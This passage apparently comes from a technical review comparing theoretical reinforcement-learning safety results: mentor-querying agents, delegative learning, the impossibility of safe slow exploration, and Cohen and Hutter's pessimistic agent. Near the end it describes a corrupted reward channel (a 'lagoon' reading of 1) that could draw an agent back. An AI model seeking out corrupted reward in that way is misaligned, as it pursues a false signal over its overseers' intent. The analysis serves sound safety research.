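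In general, regret and the number of questions are both of order $t^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on $t$. The table compares the two papers' rates for a million steps.

| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe, 2024 paper | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 paper | Average regret in reward, 2025 paper | Share of steps with a question, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
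| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 1 percent only after about $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, because the agent has to cover the whole space with questions. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

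The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. It doesn't need to know $L$, but the regret bound is proportional to $L$, which is very large if safe and fatal states are very close together. In one of the paper's examples, a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm. A good measure of similarity would then have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as quite different.

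For one-dimensional states, the regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent has the same exponent as in delegative reinforcement learning, three quarters. But in a million steps, their agent needs on the order of 31,600 questions, while Kosoy's needs on the order of 32 delegations. Kosoy's agent can also learn to do better than its advisor, because it sees the reward. Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, but it has no reward channel that could be corrupted.

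### Why exploring slowly doesn't avoid the traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that an agent without a mentor cannot protect itself by exploring very rarely if it must eventually become optimal in every environment of a broad class. As long as a course of action is untried, it may be the best one in some environment that fits all the observations so far, and an agent that never tries it would fail in that environment.

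This reasoning requires that something better could still exist, so the theorem has a "No Heaven Assumption", which excludes environments where the agent can count on near-maximal reward forever and could safely stop exploring. According to the paper, its results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. The results show that any event, including the agent's destruction, eventually happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

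A product of probabilities shows why slow exploration is no protection. Suppose one action is fatal, and from the second step on the agent tries it with probability $1/k$ at step $k$. If it could survive its attempts, it would make only about 13 in a million steps, too few to matter for average regret. But its chance of surviving $t$ steps is

$$\Big(1-\frac12\Big)\Big(1-\frac13\Big)\cdots\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)=\frac1t$$

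or one in a million after a million steps. If it tries the action with probability $1/k^2$ instead, its chance of surviving forever is one half. However, it then also has an even chance of never trying the action at all, so it can't be sure of becoming optimal in an environment where that action is the best one.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised Bayesian agent that can let a mentor act. The agent considers a set of models that are plausible given its observations and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A parameter controls how many models the agent considers, and so how pessimistic it is.

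The safety theorem covers certain kinds of events that have never happened before. Past observations can't rule out a model in which such an event ends all reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent takes this model into account and so, with high probability, avoids causing the event. The theorem requires the agent's models to be rich enough to include these possibilities, which limits how much computation recognising the event may take.

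Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee applies to the agent's performance from the situation it has already reached, so it doesn't bound regret measured from the start.

The safety result also doesn't cover every kind of corruption. Cohen and Hutter define events in terms of the agent's history of actions and observations, so the agent can avoid a new form of corruption only if something in that history would reveal it. The history would reveal a first entry into the lagoon, because the agent knows its own location. But if the mentor has ever steered into the lagoon, entering it is no longer unprecedented, and the recorded reading of 1 gives the agent a reason to return.
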